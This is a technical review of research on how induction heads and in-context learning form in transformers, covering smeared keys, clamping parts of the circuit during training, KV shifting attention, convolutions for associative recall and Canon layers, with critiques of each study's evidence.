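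The in-context learning score also calls for caution because damage to a model can increase it. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads in their small attention-only models raised the score. They suggest that some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge of language and from repetition in the context, so when a model loses some of the first ability, the second can improve its predictions more. Smeared keys could conceivably raise the score in a similar way by interfering with ordinary attention, though this seems unlikely because training can return $\sigma$ to nearly 1 wherever mixing does harm.

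### "Minimal mechanism" and the strength of the evidence

Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning in transformers. The phrase fits in that a very small change greatly increased in-context learning in a model that had little. But the change added a route for information about the previous token, so it is evidence about induction heads only if the model used that route for induction. Showing that the mechanism is minimal would also require testing other small additions and finding that they fail.

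The mechanism is simpler than that of many induction heads, which approximately match several preceding tokens, according to Olsson and colleagues. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, explained the benefit of matching several tokens in a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP. If a headline reads "Red cat found in Berkeley" and the text repeats it, the second "in" alone does little to help the model predict "Berkeley", because the word is so common. The whole phrase "Red cat found in" is a much better guide.

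A one-layer model with smeared keys can't match phrases in this way, because its query contains only the current token and each key includes only one earlier token. A two-layer model with smeared keys can do so if a first-layer head copies the previous token forward. The second-layer query can then contain the last two tokens. The smeared key can contain the corresponding pair from earlier in the text, because it draws on the residual stream one position back, where the first-layer head has already added the token before that. The modification might therefore help a two-layer model form better induction heads, and form them earlier.

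Olsson and colleagues rated how strongly each of their arguments supports two claims, that induction heads contribute some of a model's in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. For both claims, they rated the evidence from smeared keys as medium for small models, with or without MLPs, and weak for large ones. They explain that the change makes a bigger difference in smaller models. They rated test-time ablation as strong evidence for both claims in small attention-only models.

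The medium rating seems right for the kind of small model they tested, given the clear one-layer result and the lack of repeated runs. It is generous for the other kind if they trained no smeared versions of it. The weak rating for large models is based entirely on extrapolation, since the deepest smeared model they present has two layers and their largest ordinary model has 40.

They give two reasons why the conclusion might not carry over. Induction may be only one of several mechanisms in a large model, and the mechanism may change during training. Such a change might not show in the in-context learning score. The score stays level while predictions at token 50 keep improving, so the same difference probably becomes harder to achieve as training continues. A large model might first reach that score through induction and later maintain it partly by other means. An experiment on how the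 score first rises could not detect this.

### Two informal experiments on artificial sequences

Two forum posts describe similar experiments with much smaller models. Neither used ordinary text, so the results can show whether a model learns to copy repeated sequences, but not whether this copying accounts for the in-context learning score.

The first experiment compared a one-layer, attention-only model with smeared keys to ordinary models of one and two layers. Each model had four heads, an inner dimension of 32 and between 5,000 and 10,000 parameters. The models trained for 10,000 updates on 24-letter sequences, in which a random block of six letters appeared four times in a row.

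The one-layer model with smeared keys reached a loss of 1.24 nats per letter, slightly better than the ordinary two-layer model's 1.40. A perfect model would score about 0.8, because the first six letters are unpredictable and have a loss of $\ln 26 \approx 3.26$ nats each. Both models had therefore learned much of the task.

The task does not require induction. Every block had six letters, so the correct answer was always five positions back, and a head could find it from position alone. The post summarises the smeared model's method as copying the letter five positions back. Two of the model's four heads instead lowered the probability of letters that had appeared recently. This helps when there are only 26 letters but would help much less with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

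Another test used strings containing two different blocks. When the string then repeated the later block, the smeared model had a loss of 0.73 and the two-layer model 6.42. When it repeated the earlier block, the smeared model had a loss of 0.99 and the two-layer model 0.73. The two models had therefore learned different procedures, although their losses on normal test sequences were similar. The post tentatively suggests that the two-layer model looks for the first occurrence of the next letter and the smeared model looks for the latest one. A one-layer model that acquires a behaviour through smeared keys may therefore be a poor guide to how a deeper model produces the same behaviour.

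The second experiment left the keys unchanged and let one head read the output of another head in the same layer. Each sequence repeated a block of 16 to 48 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 256. Because the block length varied, copying from a fixed distance would not work. An ordinary one-layer model learned only to spread its attention over positions roughly one block back. Its loss fell from 5.7 to about 2.8 nats, equivalent to choosing at random among 16 tokens. The model with two heads in sequence formed an induction head slightly earlier than a two-layer model, but the two-layer model eventually predicted more accurately.

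The pattern was similar across several random seeds. Corrupting the input to the keys did more harm than corrupting the input to the queries or values, as expected if the heads were using K-composition. However, two heads in sequence amount to two small attention layers. The experiment therefore supports the claim that one head needs to read another's output in an otherwise standard transformer, but it does not test the smeared-key shortcut, which removes that need.

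## Fixing parts of the circuit in place during training

Smeared keys provide one ingredient of induction, and the model must learn the rest during training. Clamping can provide any part of the circuit in finished form, so researchers can fix different parts in different runs and see how the rest forms. Singh and colleagues did this with a network small enough that an ordinary training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

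### A labelling task with two examples

Each training sequence contains two characters from Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. A label follows each one, and then one of the two characters appears again. The model must give that character's label, so for the sequence A 0 B 1 A the answer is 0. There are five possible labels, and the pairing of characters with labels changes at random between sequences, so the model has to find the answer in the context.

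A fixed image-recognition network converts the drawings to vectors. Most experiments used one drawing each of 50 characters. Setting aside a fifth of the possible label pairs for testing leaves 78,400 different training sequences. The model has two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLPs and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Only its final prediction counts towards the loss.

Early in training, the loss settles at about 0.69 nats (ln 2) and accuracy at 50%. By then the model divides its probability between the two labels in the sequence but cannot identify the correct one. The loss then falls abruptly as induction heads form, and accuracy reaches 99.99%. The trained model also does well on new characters and new label pairs, so it has not simply memorised the sequences.

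This phase change is a drop in the loss itself, on a task that requires little besides induction. The experiments can therefore show how the parts of an induction circuit depend on each other, but not how induction forms alongside everything else a language model learns.

### Why parts that depend on each other form late

Singh and colleagues based their method on the toy problem described earlier, in which three vectors must jointly match a target. Replacing each vector with a single number gives a simpler version. It is only an illustration, but one can work out the times by hand:

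$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\,bc$$

The equations for $b$ and $c$ have the same form. The product $abc$ should equal 1, and all three numbers start at 0.01.

If training has to learn all three, they stay equal, and their common value $x$ follows $dx/dt = x^2(1 - x^3)$. While $x$ is small, the right side is nearly $x^2$, so $x \approx 1/(100 - t)$. $x$ reaches only 0.02 by $t = 50$ and 0.1 by $t = 90$, but it is close to 1 by about $t = 100$.

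Clamping $c$ at 1 changes the equation to $dx/dt = x(1 - x^2)$. Now $x$ initially grows exponentially, as $0.01e^t$, and a hundredfold increase at that rate takes $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. Clamping both $b$ and $c$ leaves $da/dt = 1 - a$, so $a$ approaches its target exponentially, with a time constant of 1 and no plateau.

| Numbers still to learn | Initial growth rate | Time until $abc = 0.5$ | Loss curve |
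|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 0.0001 | 99 | long plateau, then a steep drop |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.01 | 4.6 | short plateau, then a steep drop |
| $a$ | 0.99 | 0.7 | exponential fall from the start |

Singh and colleagues proved that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point, where the loss surface is flat but some directions lead downwards. With three vectors, the surface is very flat near this point. In the scalar version, moving all three numbers from 0 to 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.000001, compared with about 0.0001 when $c$ is clamped at 1 and the other two move by the same amount.

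The times depend heavily on the starting values. Starting at 0.005 would double the time for three numbers but add only 0.7 to the time for two. The times are also for plain gradient descent, whereas Singh and colleagues trained their network with Adam, an optimiser that scales updates according to the recent size of the gradients. Small gradients therefore delay the network less than the toy problem, so the toy problem is a better guide to the shape of a loss curve than to how long training takes.

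Even the shape of the loss curve can mislead about how many parts are left to learn. If $a$ and $b$ both started at 0.5, with $c$ clamped, the loss would fall immediately even though the model still had to learn two numbers. A smooth curve shows only that the remaining parts do not delay each other much.

### Five steps and the clamps that supply them

Singh and colleagues divide the induction circuit into five steps.

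| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A first-layer head attends from each position to the one before it |
| 2 | The head copies the content it finds there into the current position |
| 3 | A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream |
| 4 | The head matches the query to the key that contains the same character |
| 5 | The head copies the label at that position into the prediction |

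Each clamp supplies the activations that a perfect version of one or more steps would produce. To supply step 1, Singh and colleagues fixed one first-layer head's attention weight on the previous token at 1. Supplying steps 1 and 2 together takes two runs through the network. In the first run, the second layer computes its attention patterns from a modified input. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, this input is A A 0 B A, in which the second, third and fourth positions each hold the content of the position before. The second run applies those patterns to values computed from the original sequence. This clamp makes the task slightly easier than a real previous-token head would, because a real head adds its output to a stream that already contains the current token, whereas the clamp keeps the two separate.

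Another clamp fixes a second-layer head's attention on the correct label, so the model only has to learn to read the value and copy it. The opposite clamp supplies only those two operations, by using the head's attention scores for the two labels in the sequence directly as those labels' logits and ruling out the other three labels.

| Supplied throughout training | Still to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
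| Nothing | The whole circuit | Phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Steps 2 to 5 | Nearly the same as with nothing supplied |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sharper phase change lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a phase change lasting about 50,000 |
| The previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to exponential |
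| Attention to the correct label | Copying | Smooth exponential |

The "iterations" are probably individual sequences. An ordinary run used 1 million sequences in batches of 32, or about 31,000 updates, so a phase change of 200,000 updates would not fit.

Matching (which includes reading the queries and keys) and copying each train almost smoothly when the rest of the circuit is in place. When both have to be learned, there is a phase change, so they must delay each other. A phase change also occurs when only copying is supplied, but it largely disappears when a clamp supplies the previous-token head as well. The previous-token head therefore also interacts with matching. Singh and colleagues conclude that the phase change comes mainly from the interaction of the previous-token, matching and copying subcircuits. Earlier explanations focused on how the induction head finds the right token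 and often assumed that copying was easy.

The evidence that the previous-token head is a single part is weaker. None of these clamps supplies matching and copying together, so no run shows the previous-token head forming alone. Its two steps, attending and copying forward, might also delay each other. But copying a label also involves multiplying several matrices, and it still trains smoothly. Matrices with ordinary random starting values may already pass on enough of the signal to avoid a long plateau.

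Singh and colleagues also clamped one second-layer head to attend imperfectly to the correct label, while leaving the other second-layer heads free to learn. Learning slowed as they split the clamped head's attention more evenly between the two labels. When the split was equal, the ordinary phase change returned, because the network learned through the other heads instead.

When the clamped head attended only to the wrong label, learning became exponential again. The network learned to copy both labels from the context and subtract the wrong one. Singh and colleagues sometimes saw this circuit form naturally with only two possible labels, but not with more. A clamp can therefore produce a circuit that would not otherwise form, so the speed of a clamped run may not always reflect how the ordinary circuit forms.

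### More characters and more labels

Increasing the number of characters or the number of labels delays the phase change. The unclamped loss curves look similar in both cases, but clamping shows that the delays have different causes.

When the rest of the circuit is in place, matching takes longer to learn with more characters, but copying does not. With more labels, copying takes much longer to learn, but matching does not. Singh and colleagues suggest that more characters require more precise matching and more labels require more precise copying.

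Supplying only the previous-token head would not have revealed this, because training then has to learn matching and copying together, and both changes to the data slow it down. The pattern held for most of the five sets of initial weights, although ordinary training sometimes took no longer with 15 labels than with 10.

They add that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. They did not test this, and a test would be harder to interpret than their own experiment. In ordinary text, the tokens to match and the tokens to copy come from the same vocabulary, so enlarging it would affect both subcircuits.

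### Training with one second-layer head

Singh and colleagues also ran an architectural knockout, training the network with seven of its eight second-layer heads switched off from the start. They repeated this with each head as the one left on, always using the same initial weights. Whichever head was left on, the network reached the same near-perfect accuracy as the full network, but the phase change came later.

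Test-time ablation can understate what a head is able to learn. When Singh and colleagues switched off the other seven heads in the finished full network, second-layer head 2 was right only 75% of the time. Yet the same head learned the task almost perfectly when it was the only one available during training. It was probably weak in the full network because other heads had already reduced the loss so much that little training signal remained.

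Head 3 learned fastest alone, and it was also the first to form in the full network and became the strongest. The other heads did not form in order of how fast they learned alone. Head 1 formed second in the full network but was the third slowest by itself. Pairing Head 3 with any one other head brought the loss curve close to that of the full network, so a single extra head provided most of the gain in speed.

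The number of heads can therefore change when a circuit forms without changing which steps it needs, so a fair comparison of timing must also use models with the same number of heads.

### Clamps that supply too much or take something away

One way to clamp weights is to take the finished first layer from a trained network, freeze it in a new network and train only the second layer. Singh and colleagues tried this and found that the result depended on where the frozen weights came from.

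Three networks trained from different initial weights all formed working previous-token heads. A second layer was then trained on top of each frozen first layer, always starting from the first network's initial weights. It learned much faster on the first network's first layer than on either of the other two.

The reason is that the same information can occupy different directions in the residual stream. Suppose one first layer writes the previous token as a vector $x$, and another writes a rotated version, $Rx$. A second layer with key matrix $W_K$ can read the first version. To compute the same keys from the rotated one, it needs a different matrix:

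$$(W_K R^{-1})(Rx) = W_K x$$

Both first layers work perfectly, but the second layer has to learn where to read their output. The first network's trained first layer developed alongside a second layer that started from the same initial weights, so it already suited those weights. Freezing it therefore supplies part of step 3 along with steps 1 and 2, which makes the previous-token head seem like a bigger obstacle than it is. Clamping activations avoids this dependence on one set of weights.

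An activation clamp can also remove functions from a model. Fixing the attention of one or even several first-layer heads on the previous token hardly changed the loss curve, but fixing all eight slowed learning severely.

Singh and colleagues suspect that some first-layer heads normally help with copying by supplying information that the second layer uses to compute its values. Their evidence comes from ablations of the trained network, in which they removed groups of first-layer heads while restoring either the second layer's original attention patterns or its original values.

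| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with original attention patterns | Accuracy with original values |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

Removing the previous-token heads did almost no harm once the second layer had its original attention patterns back, so they mainly direct that layer's attention. Removing the other five heads did almost no harm once the second layer had its original values, so they mainly contribute to what it copies. Forcing all eight to attend to the previous token turns five heads that help with copying into unnecessary previous-token heads. This is a good explanation for the slowdown, but Singh and colleagues did not test it by training.

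### Why snapshots cannot show what causes a delay

Researchers more often study circuit formation with progress measures, which they calculate from successive snapshots of an ordinary training run. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, used four of them on a similar task, with eight labelled items in each sequence and 32 possible labels. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP that predicted the label.

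The network's accuracy rose slowly and then jumped. During the slow phase, the network learned to predict one of the eight labels in the sequence, and the final item began to attend more to labels than to other items. The attention patterns of an induction head appeared only at the jump. These measurements alone could not show whether either early change helped the induction head form.

Reddy therefore turned to a minimal model with three adjustable attention parameters. Fixing one at zero stopped the final item from favouring labels, yet the jump still occurred. To remove the slow phase, Reddy used only eight labels, all of which appeared in every sequence, so information about which labels were present was of no use to the model. Only two of six runs then learned to use the context, and the other four settled on a poorer solution. The full network also learned reliably only when the total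 number of labels exceeded the number in each sequence.

Two quantities had risen before the jump. One was not necessary for training, but removing the phase associated with the other often prevented the induction head from forming. The second test is harder to interpret because it also changed the task. Copying evidently has some use before matching works, since it lets the model rule out absent labels. In the toy problem, by contrast, none of the three numbers is useful until the other two have grown.

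Evidence from progress measures remains correlational even when the measure involves an intervention. Singh and colleagues took snapshots of an ordinary training run, gave each one perfect attention to the correct label, and measured the loss to see how well the network could copy at that point. Copying improved abruptly by this measure, but it improves smoothly when attention is clamped this way throughout training. In the ordinary run, copying had been receiving only a weak training signal because matching did not yet work.

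Progress measures need only saved snapshots, whereas clamping requires retraining, and each clamped iteration takes about three times as much computation as measuring a snapshot. Singh and colleagues note that clamping could still take less computation overall if the isolated subcircuits form quickly enough.

### Three dimensions and the length of the context

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives a similar division of the circuit mathematically. Its model has two layers with one head each. It places each layer's output beside the input instead of adding the two, so information from different sources never overlaps. Each sequence contains $N$ pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again.

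The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, training changes the weights in only 19 dimensions, however many weights the model has. In the experiments, three of these dimensions grew much larger than the rest. These three control attention to the previous token, matching, and copying the label to the output, and they correspond closely to the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues identified.

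A further experiment allowed training to change only these three dimensions, which amounts to an extreme architectural knockout. The induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner, so it did not need the other 16. This is good evidence for the simplified model, but a standard transformer also has to learn to separate information that overlaps in the residual stream.

The three parts formed in a fixed order. Copying came first, after a time proportional to $N$. Matching came next and attention to the previous token came last, both after a time proportional to $N^2$.

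Copying can start early because an untrained head averages everything in the context, and that average includes the correct label. Matching then depends on how much attention the correct label pays to its own item in the first layer. If $p$ is this share of attention and $m$ is the strength of matching, the paper's equations give approximately

$$\frac{dm}{dt} \approx \frac{p}{N}$$

once copying is in place and while $m$ is small. An untrained first layer spreads its attention evenly, so $p$ is only $1/(2N-1)$, and matching grows at a rate of about $1/(2N^2)$. This is the source of the quadratic delay. Once matching works, there is a strong training signal for attention to the previous token, which then forms quickly.

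Clamping attention entirely to the previous token would make $p$ equal to 1 from the start. By the same equation, matching would then take time proportional to $N$ instead of $N^2$. It would at first grow almost 2,000 times as fast with 1,000 pairs, but only three times as fast with two pairs. The paper reports no such experiment.

The proof of the quadratic delay assumes that all weights start at zero, the input vectors are perpendicular, the model can learn only the three dimensions, and the question always concerns the last pair. Simulations matched this result, but they used the same assumptions.

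In the simplified model, doubling the context length $N$ roughly quadruples the training time, but language models behave differently. In the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted, the number of training tokens before induction heads emerge grows only as the context length to the power of 0.38. Since a longer context also puts more tokens into each update, doubling it reduces the number of updates by about 35%. One likely reason for the difference is that the simplified model makes one prediction per sequence, while a language model learns from every position and can benefit from repetitions that are close together. The quadratic law therefore shows how the parts can delay each other in a long context, but it does not predict when induction heads will form in a language model.

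### How the clamps compare with smeared keys

Fixing attention on the previous token barely affected Singh and colleagues' network, but smeared keys made the phase change happen earlier in a two-layer language model. These results are compatible because the two interventions supply different things.

The attention clamp fixes only where a first-layer head attends. The head still has to learn to copy information from that position, and the second layer has to learn to build its keys from the copy. A smeared key already contains the previous token's key, so it provides both the attention and the copying. It is therefore more like clamping the whole previous-token head, which made the phase change much shorter. Someone who tried only the attention clamp could wrongly conclude that the previous-token head has little influence on timing.

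The clamps also help explain why the one-layer model with smeared keys improved abruptly. That model still has to learn matching and copying, and learning these two was enough to produce a phase change in the clamped network.

The correspondence isn't exact, since a smeared key mixes the two tokens and the clamp keeps them apart. Smeared keys also supply part of step 3, because the same key matrix reads both tokens and the head does not have to learn to read the previous token from a separate place.

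Sequence length may also matter. Singh and colleagues used only two pairs per sequence, and by the equation above, perfect attention to the previous token would speed up matching only modestly in that case. In a language model with a context of thousands of tokens, an untrained head gives the previous token a tiny share of its attention, so the same clamp might have a much larger effect. Repeating the attention clamp with more pairs per sequence would test this.

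## Adding short-range mixing, from one-layer models to billions of parameters

Smeared keys add almost no parameters or compute, so the same idea might also improve practical language models. Researchers have since tried several kinds of short-range mixing, which combines each token's information with that of the tokens just before it. Their models range from a single layer to 19 billion parameters. The small experiments include some of the controls that the smeared-key experiment lacked. The large ones mainly test whether loss and benchmark scores improve, rather than how circuits form.

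### Shifting keys and values separately

*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* describes a route addition that treats keys and values separately. Mingyu Xu and colleagues at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, gave each head four extra trainable numbers:

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

The parameters $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ start at random values between 0 and 1, with $\alpha_2 = 1-\alpha_1$ and $\beta_2 = 1-\beta_1$. During training, all four can take any value, including negative ones.

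Suppose the model has read X A B C A, and a head looks for matches with the final A. What it copies depends on where its keys and values come from:

| Key | Value | What the head copies |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | Current token | A |
| Previous token | Current token | B |
| Current token | Previous token | X and C, the tokens before each A |
| Previous token | Previous token | A |

KV shifting can form an induction head in a single layer by taking the key from the previous token and the value from the current one. Smeared keys can produce the same setting because it leaves the values unmixed. The size limit on one-layer transformers doesn't apply to either method because each key depends on a neighbouring token.

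However, negative weights give KV shifting an advantage. In a trained 2.9-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues found a set of weights with $\alpha_1 = 0.08$, $\alpha_2 = 0.43$, $\beta_1 = 0.34$ and $\beta_2 = -0.15$. These weights draw the key mostly from the previous token and subtract some of the previous token's value from the current token's. If such a head copied what it found in the example, it would make B more likely and A less likely, which a smeared key cannot do.

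The random starting values also matter, because about a quarter of heads start with $\alpha_1$ below 0.5 and $\beta_1$ above 0.5 and so lean towards induction before any training. KV shifting is therefore between an ordinary route addition and a clamp.

Xu and colleagues also argue that KV shifting lets induction work in a narrower model. An ordinary induction circuit has to hold two tokens' identities at each position, so their two-layer construction uses a residual stream twice as wide as a token vector. Their one-layer construction with KV shifting needs no extra width. They acknowledge that these constructions show only what width is sufficient, so an ordinary model might need less.

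### Induction and memorisation in small models

Xu and colleagues first trained models with about 20 million parameters on random sequences from a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens. Whenever a token reappeared, the same token followed it as before. The distance between repetitions varied, so a head could not solve the task by looking back a fixed number of positions.

A standard one-layer model had difficulty learning this. A standard two-layer model and a one-layer model with KV shifting both learned it perfectly. The shifted model learned much faster than the two-layer model, with half as many parameters. Adding layers to the standard model, for a total of four, did not make it learn faster.

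Some of this speed may come from heads that leaned towards induction from the start. The test also covers only short distances, because the published script scores the first repetition in each sequence. Each sequence draws its tokens from a set of 512, so it typically has its first repetition after about 30 tokens.

When Xu and colleagues reduced the width from 1,024 to 8, the standard two-layer model performed very poorly and did not even learn to restrict its guesses to tokens that had already appeared. They see this as support for their argument about width. But 8 dimensions are very few for a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about models of normal width.

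A second experiment helps to rule out the possibility that KV shifting simply makes models easier to train on any task. Xu and colleagues chose about 200 random pairs of tokens and assigned a third token to each pair. The model had to memorise these combinations and give the third token after seeing the first two. KV shifting neither helped nor hurt models with roughly 800, 400,000 and 50 million parameters.

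The memorisation task works as a specificity control because it resembles induction in most respects but doesn't need the added route. In both tasks, the model must predict the next token and can't do so from the current token alone. In the memorisation task, the same pair of tokens always has the same answer, so the model can store that answer in its weights instead of searching the context. An ordinary head can attend one position back and copy the previous token forward, and an MLP can combine the two tokens. KV shifting thus helped only on induction, for which a standard one-layer model lacks a route.

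The control would be stronger with more combinations, since larger models may memorise 200 too easily for any difference to show. The control also covers only one kind of memorisation.

### Recalling many pairs with one attention layer

*Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) used a harder recall task, multi-query associative recall. The model reads a list of pairs, such as R 8 M 5 T 2, then receives the first items of several pairs as questions and must answer each with the second item. For M, the answer is 5. The actual task has a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and any token can be a question or an answer, so the model must learn the pairs from the context. The sequences were 64 to 512 tokens long and contained 4 to 64 pairs.

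The experiments used models of six widths, from 64 to 2,048, with the learning rate tuned for each. Each layer also included an MLP. Two-layer attention models solved every version of the task, even at the smallest width, while one-layer attention models failed at every width.

On average, the one-layer models recalled one pair per sequence. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest this may reflect limited memory, but random guessing would give the same result. If a model picks one of 64 answers at random for each of 64 questions, it will get one right on average, or 1.6%. This is close to the 2% accuracy they report for one-layer attention in their comparison of architectures.

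They then added a convolution, which here means a learned weighted sum of neighbouring positions, before the model computed its queries, keys or values.

| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention, convolution on queries only | 2% |
| Attention, convolution on keys only | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on values only | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on all three | 99% |
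| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without its convolution | 98% |

Applying a convolution to the queries provides a control that the smeared-key experiment lacked. Accuracy stays at 2%, so neither extra parameters nor nearby information alone can explain why a convolution on the keys works.

The success with values is harder to explain. If the convolution mixes in only earlier positions, the value at M's position cannot include the 5 that follows it, and the key at 5's position does not include M. A head that matches tokens then has no obvious way to connect the two. If the convolution also mixes in the next position, the value at M can include 5, and the head can match M directly. Okpekpe and Orvieto do not specify which kind they used. An ordinary language model could not use the second kind, because it would reveal the token the model has to predict.

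### Loss bumps and necessary routes

The one-layer attention model's loss changed suddenly during training, but its accuracy barely improved. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that induction heads were starting to form but that one layer could not use them.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned which tokens were possible answers. Before training, it would spread its probability evenly over all 8,192 tokens, for a loss of $\ln 8192 \approx 9.0$ nats. With 16 pairs in the context, spreading it evenly over the 16 possible answers would cut the loss to $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$ nats. Accuracy would still be only about 6%, or one correct pair per sequence on average. The model could learn this without any part of an induction circuit. Okpekpe and Orvieto did not test either explanation.

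They also trained one-layer versions of two other architectures, Mamba and Hyena. Mamba is a recurrent model that reads tokens in order and keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of using attention. Hyena uses long convolutions.

| One-layer model | Sudden change in loss | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Yes | No |
| Mamba | Yes | Yes |
| Hyena | No | Yes |

We therefore cannot tell whether a model has learned to recall pairs from whether its loss changes suddenly or smoothly. Okpekpe and Orvieto write that, to their knowledge, only multilayer transformers had previously shown this kind of bump, but Hoogland and colleagues had already seen one in a one-layer language model.

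A one-layer attention model needed the convolution on its keys or values, but Mamba reached 98% without one. Its recurrent summary can evidently connect neighbouring tokens in another way, although the experiment does not show how. Not every one-layer model, then, needs information about the previous token in its keys to recall pairs, though a single attention layer may.

Even closely related architectures can give different results. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) removed the convolution from Mamba2, a later version of Mamba, which reduced its performance on several artificial tasks to about that of gated linear attention, a simpler recurrent design. Allen-Zhu used different tasks, deeper models and a fixed amount of training, and describes such results as differences in how quickly a model learns a skill, not in whether it can eventually learn it.

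A poorly chosen learning rate can also make a route seem necessary when it isn't. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba learned the recall task only within a narrow range of learning rates, which an earlier study's search had missed. Anyone who removed a component and tried only a few learning rates could mistake poor tuning for a missing ability. This is less of a concern for the one-layer attention models, because attention generally tolerated a wide range of rates and the one-layer models failed at every rate tested.

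### KV shifting at 2.9 and 19 billion parameters

Xu and colleagues also trained large language models with and without KV shifting. The 2.9-billion-parameter models had 32 layers and trained on 500 billion tokens, and the 19-billion-parameter models had 48 layers and trained on 200 billion. Each standard model had the same architecture and training set-up as its shifted counterpart. They trained each model only once, on private data.

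They averaged the results of eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. At the end of training, KV shifting had raised the average from 36.45 to 38.57 for the smaller model and from 38.06 to 38.83 for the larger one. The smaller model improved on all eight benchmarks, and the larger model on six.

The smaller shifted model had already reached an average of 36.46 after 340 billion tokens, which suggests a saving of about a third in training tokens. But these scores are unstable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the standard model rose from 30% to 37% between 420 and 500 billion tokens. On a test with two answer choices, both 19-billion-parameter models scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

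Five pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models, each pair with different initial weights and data sampling, provide better evidence of a real improvement. The model with KV shifting had a lower training loss in every pair. Its advantage in loss on new text did not shrink between 10 and 30 billion tokens of training. If KV shifting only made induction heads form earlier, the standard model should have started to catch up once it had formed its own. The persistent gap suggests that KV shifting has a lasting benefit, which could be better induction heads or something unrelated to them.

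KV shifting may make training more stable. At an unusually high learning rate, training diverged in all five standard models, while all five shifted models converged. Xu and colleagues suggest that mixing neighbouring keys and values makes them smoother and easier to optimise. They also think this may partly explain why KV shifting reduced the loss more in the 2.9-billion-parameter model, which they trained at a high learning rate, so some of that gain may be unrelated to induction.

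The improvements also extended beyond tasks that depend on using context. With KV shifting, the 2.9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 30.4% to 32.2% on a version of MMLU that measures knowledge more directly by not using the usual multiple-choice format. Xu and colleagues conclude that KV shifting also speeds up the learning of facts. It made no difference on the small memorisation task, so that control cannot show that the large model's gains come from induction.

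Xu and colleagues examined how the trained 2.9-billion-parameter model used its new routes. The model has 128 sets of keys and values, each shared by several heads. Given their random starting values, about 32 sets should have begun with more weight on the previous token's key and the current token's value, the combination that induction requires. After training, 17 sets had this combination. In 102 sets, the key and the value both came mainly from the same token, either the current one or the previous one.

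So training roughly halved the number of sets with the combination that makes one-layer induction possible. This shows that a head with access to this route will not necessarily use it for induction. The model could still have had many induction heads, since it could also build them from two layers in the usual way. The 17 sets are candidates for one-layer induction heads, but Xu and colleagues did not report whether they performed induction.

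In further experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, shifting both the keys and the values appeared to be important, although one-layer induction needs only shifted keys. This again suggests that the model uses the routes for more than induction. Extending the mixture to two or three previous tokens did not improve the loss. Neither did keeping the weights between 0 and 1 or making each pair add up to 1, as smeared keys do.

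### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu uses a broader form of mixing, called a Canon layer after the musical form in which a melody returns after a delay. It adds a weighted sum of the vectors at the current position and the three before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means each coordinate has its own weight. With suitable weights, some coordinates can hold the previous token while others hold the current one, so a later layer can distinguish them. A smeared key cannot separate the two tokens this way.

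The full design applies this mixing at four points in every layer: before attention; to the queries, keys and values; before the MLP; and inside the MLP. An 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers therefore has 128 Canon layers. This adds far more routes between nearby tokens than a smeared key does, so it is harder to attribute any gain to one circuit.

In a small test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer model with Canon layers succeeded at a width of 16, as did an ordinary two-layer model. An ordinary one-layer model needed a width of at least 128. Allen-Zhu explains that a wide enough one-layer model can gather most of the context into one position, where the MLP can find the answer. But Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer models failed to recall pairs even at a width of 2,048. Copying may be easier because a model can sometimes find the right token from its position alone.

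Allen-Zhu also tested deeper models on questions that require several steps. The context lists, in shuffled order, which item follows which, and the model must name the item that comes $k$ steps after a given one. When $k = 1$, this is essentially associative recall. On one version of the task, a standard 12-layer model had almost no success with four steps, while the same model with Canon layers scored over 50% with eight.

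Easier induction does not explain this gain well. In some experiments, models learned one-step questions equally fast with and without Canon layers, yet Canon layers greatly improved performance on questions with more steps. Adding Canon layers only to the model's first layer produced just a small part of the full gain. A model with eight or more layers already has many ways to connect two heads in sequence, so a shortcut for one-step recall doesn't help it much.

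Allen-Zhu proposes that Canon layers speed up learning that happens in stages. To answer a question with more steps, the model must improve what its lower layers compute at earlier tokens, and Canon layers give the training signal a direct path to those computations. The experiments fit this explanation but do not test it directly. Canon layers greatly improved models without built-in position information, so they seem to help a model locate nearby tokens as well.

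### Canon layers at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters

Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* found that Canon layers made little clear difference to ordinary transformers with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark scores at that size could vary by two to four percentage points between runs of the same model. Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) therefore used better data and 10 to 20 times as many training tokens.

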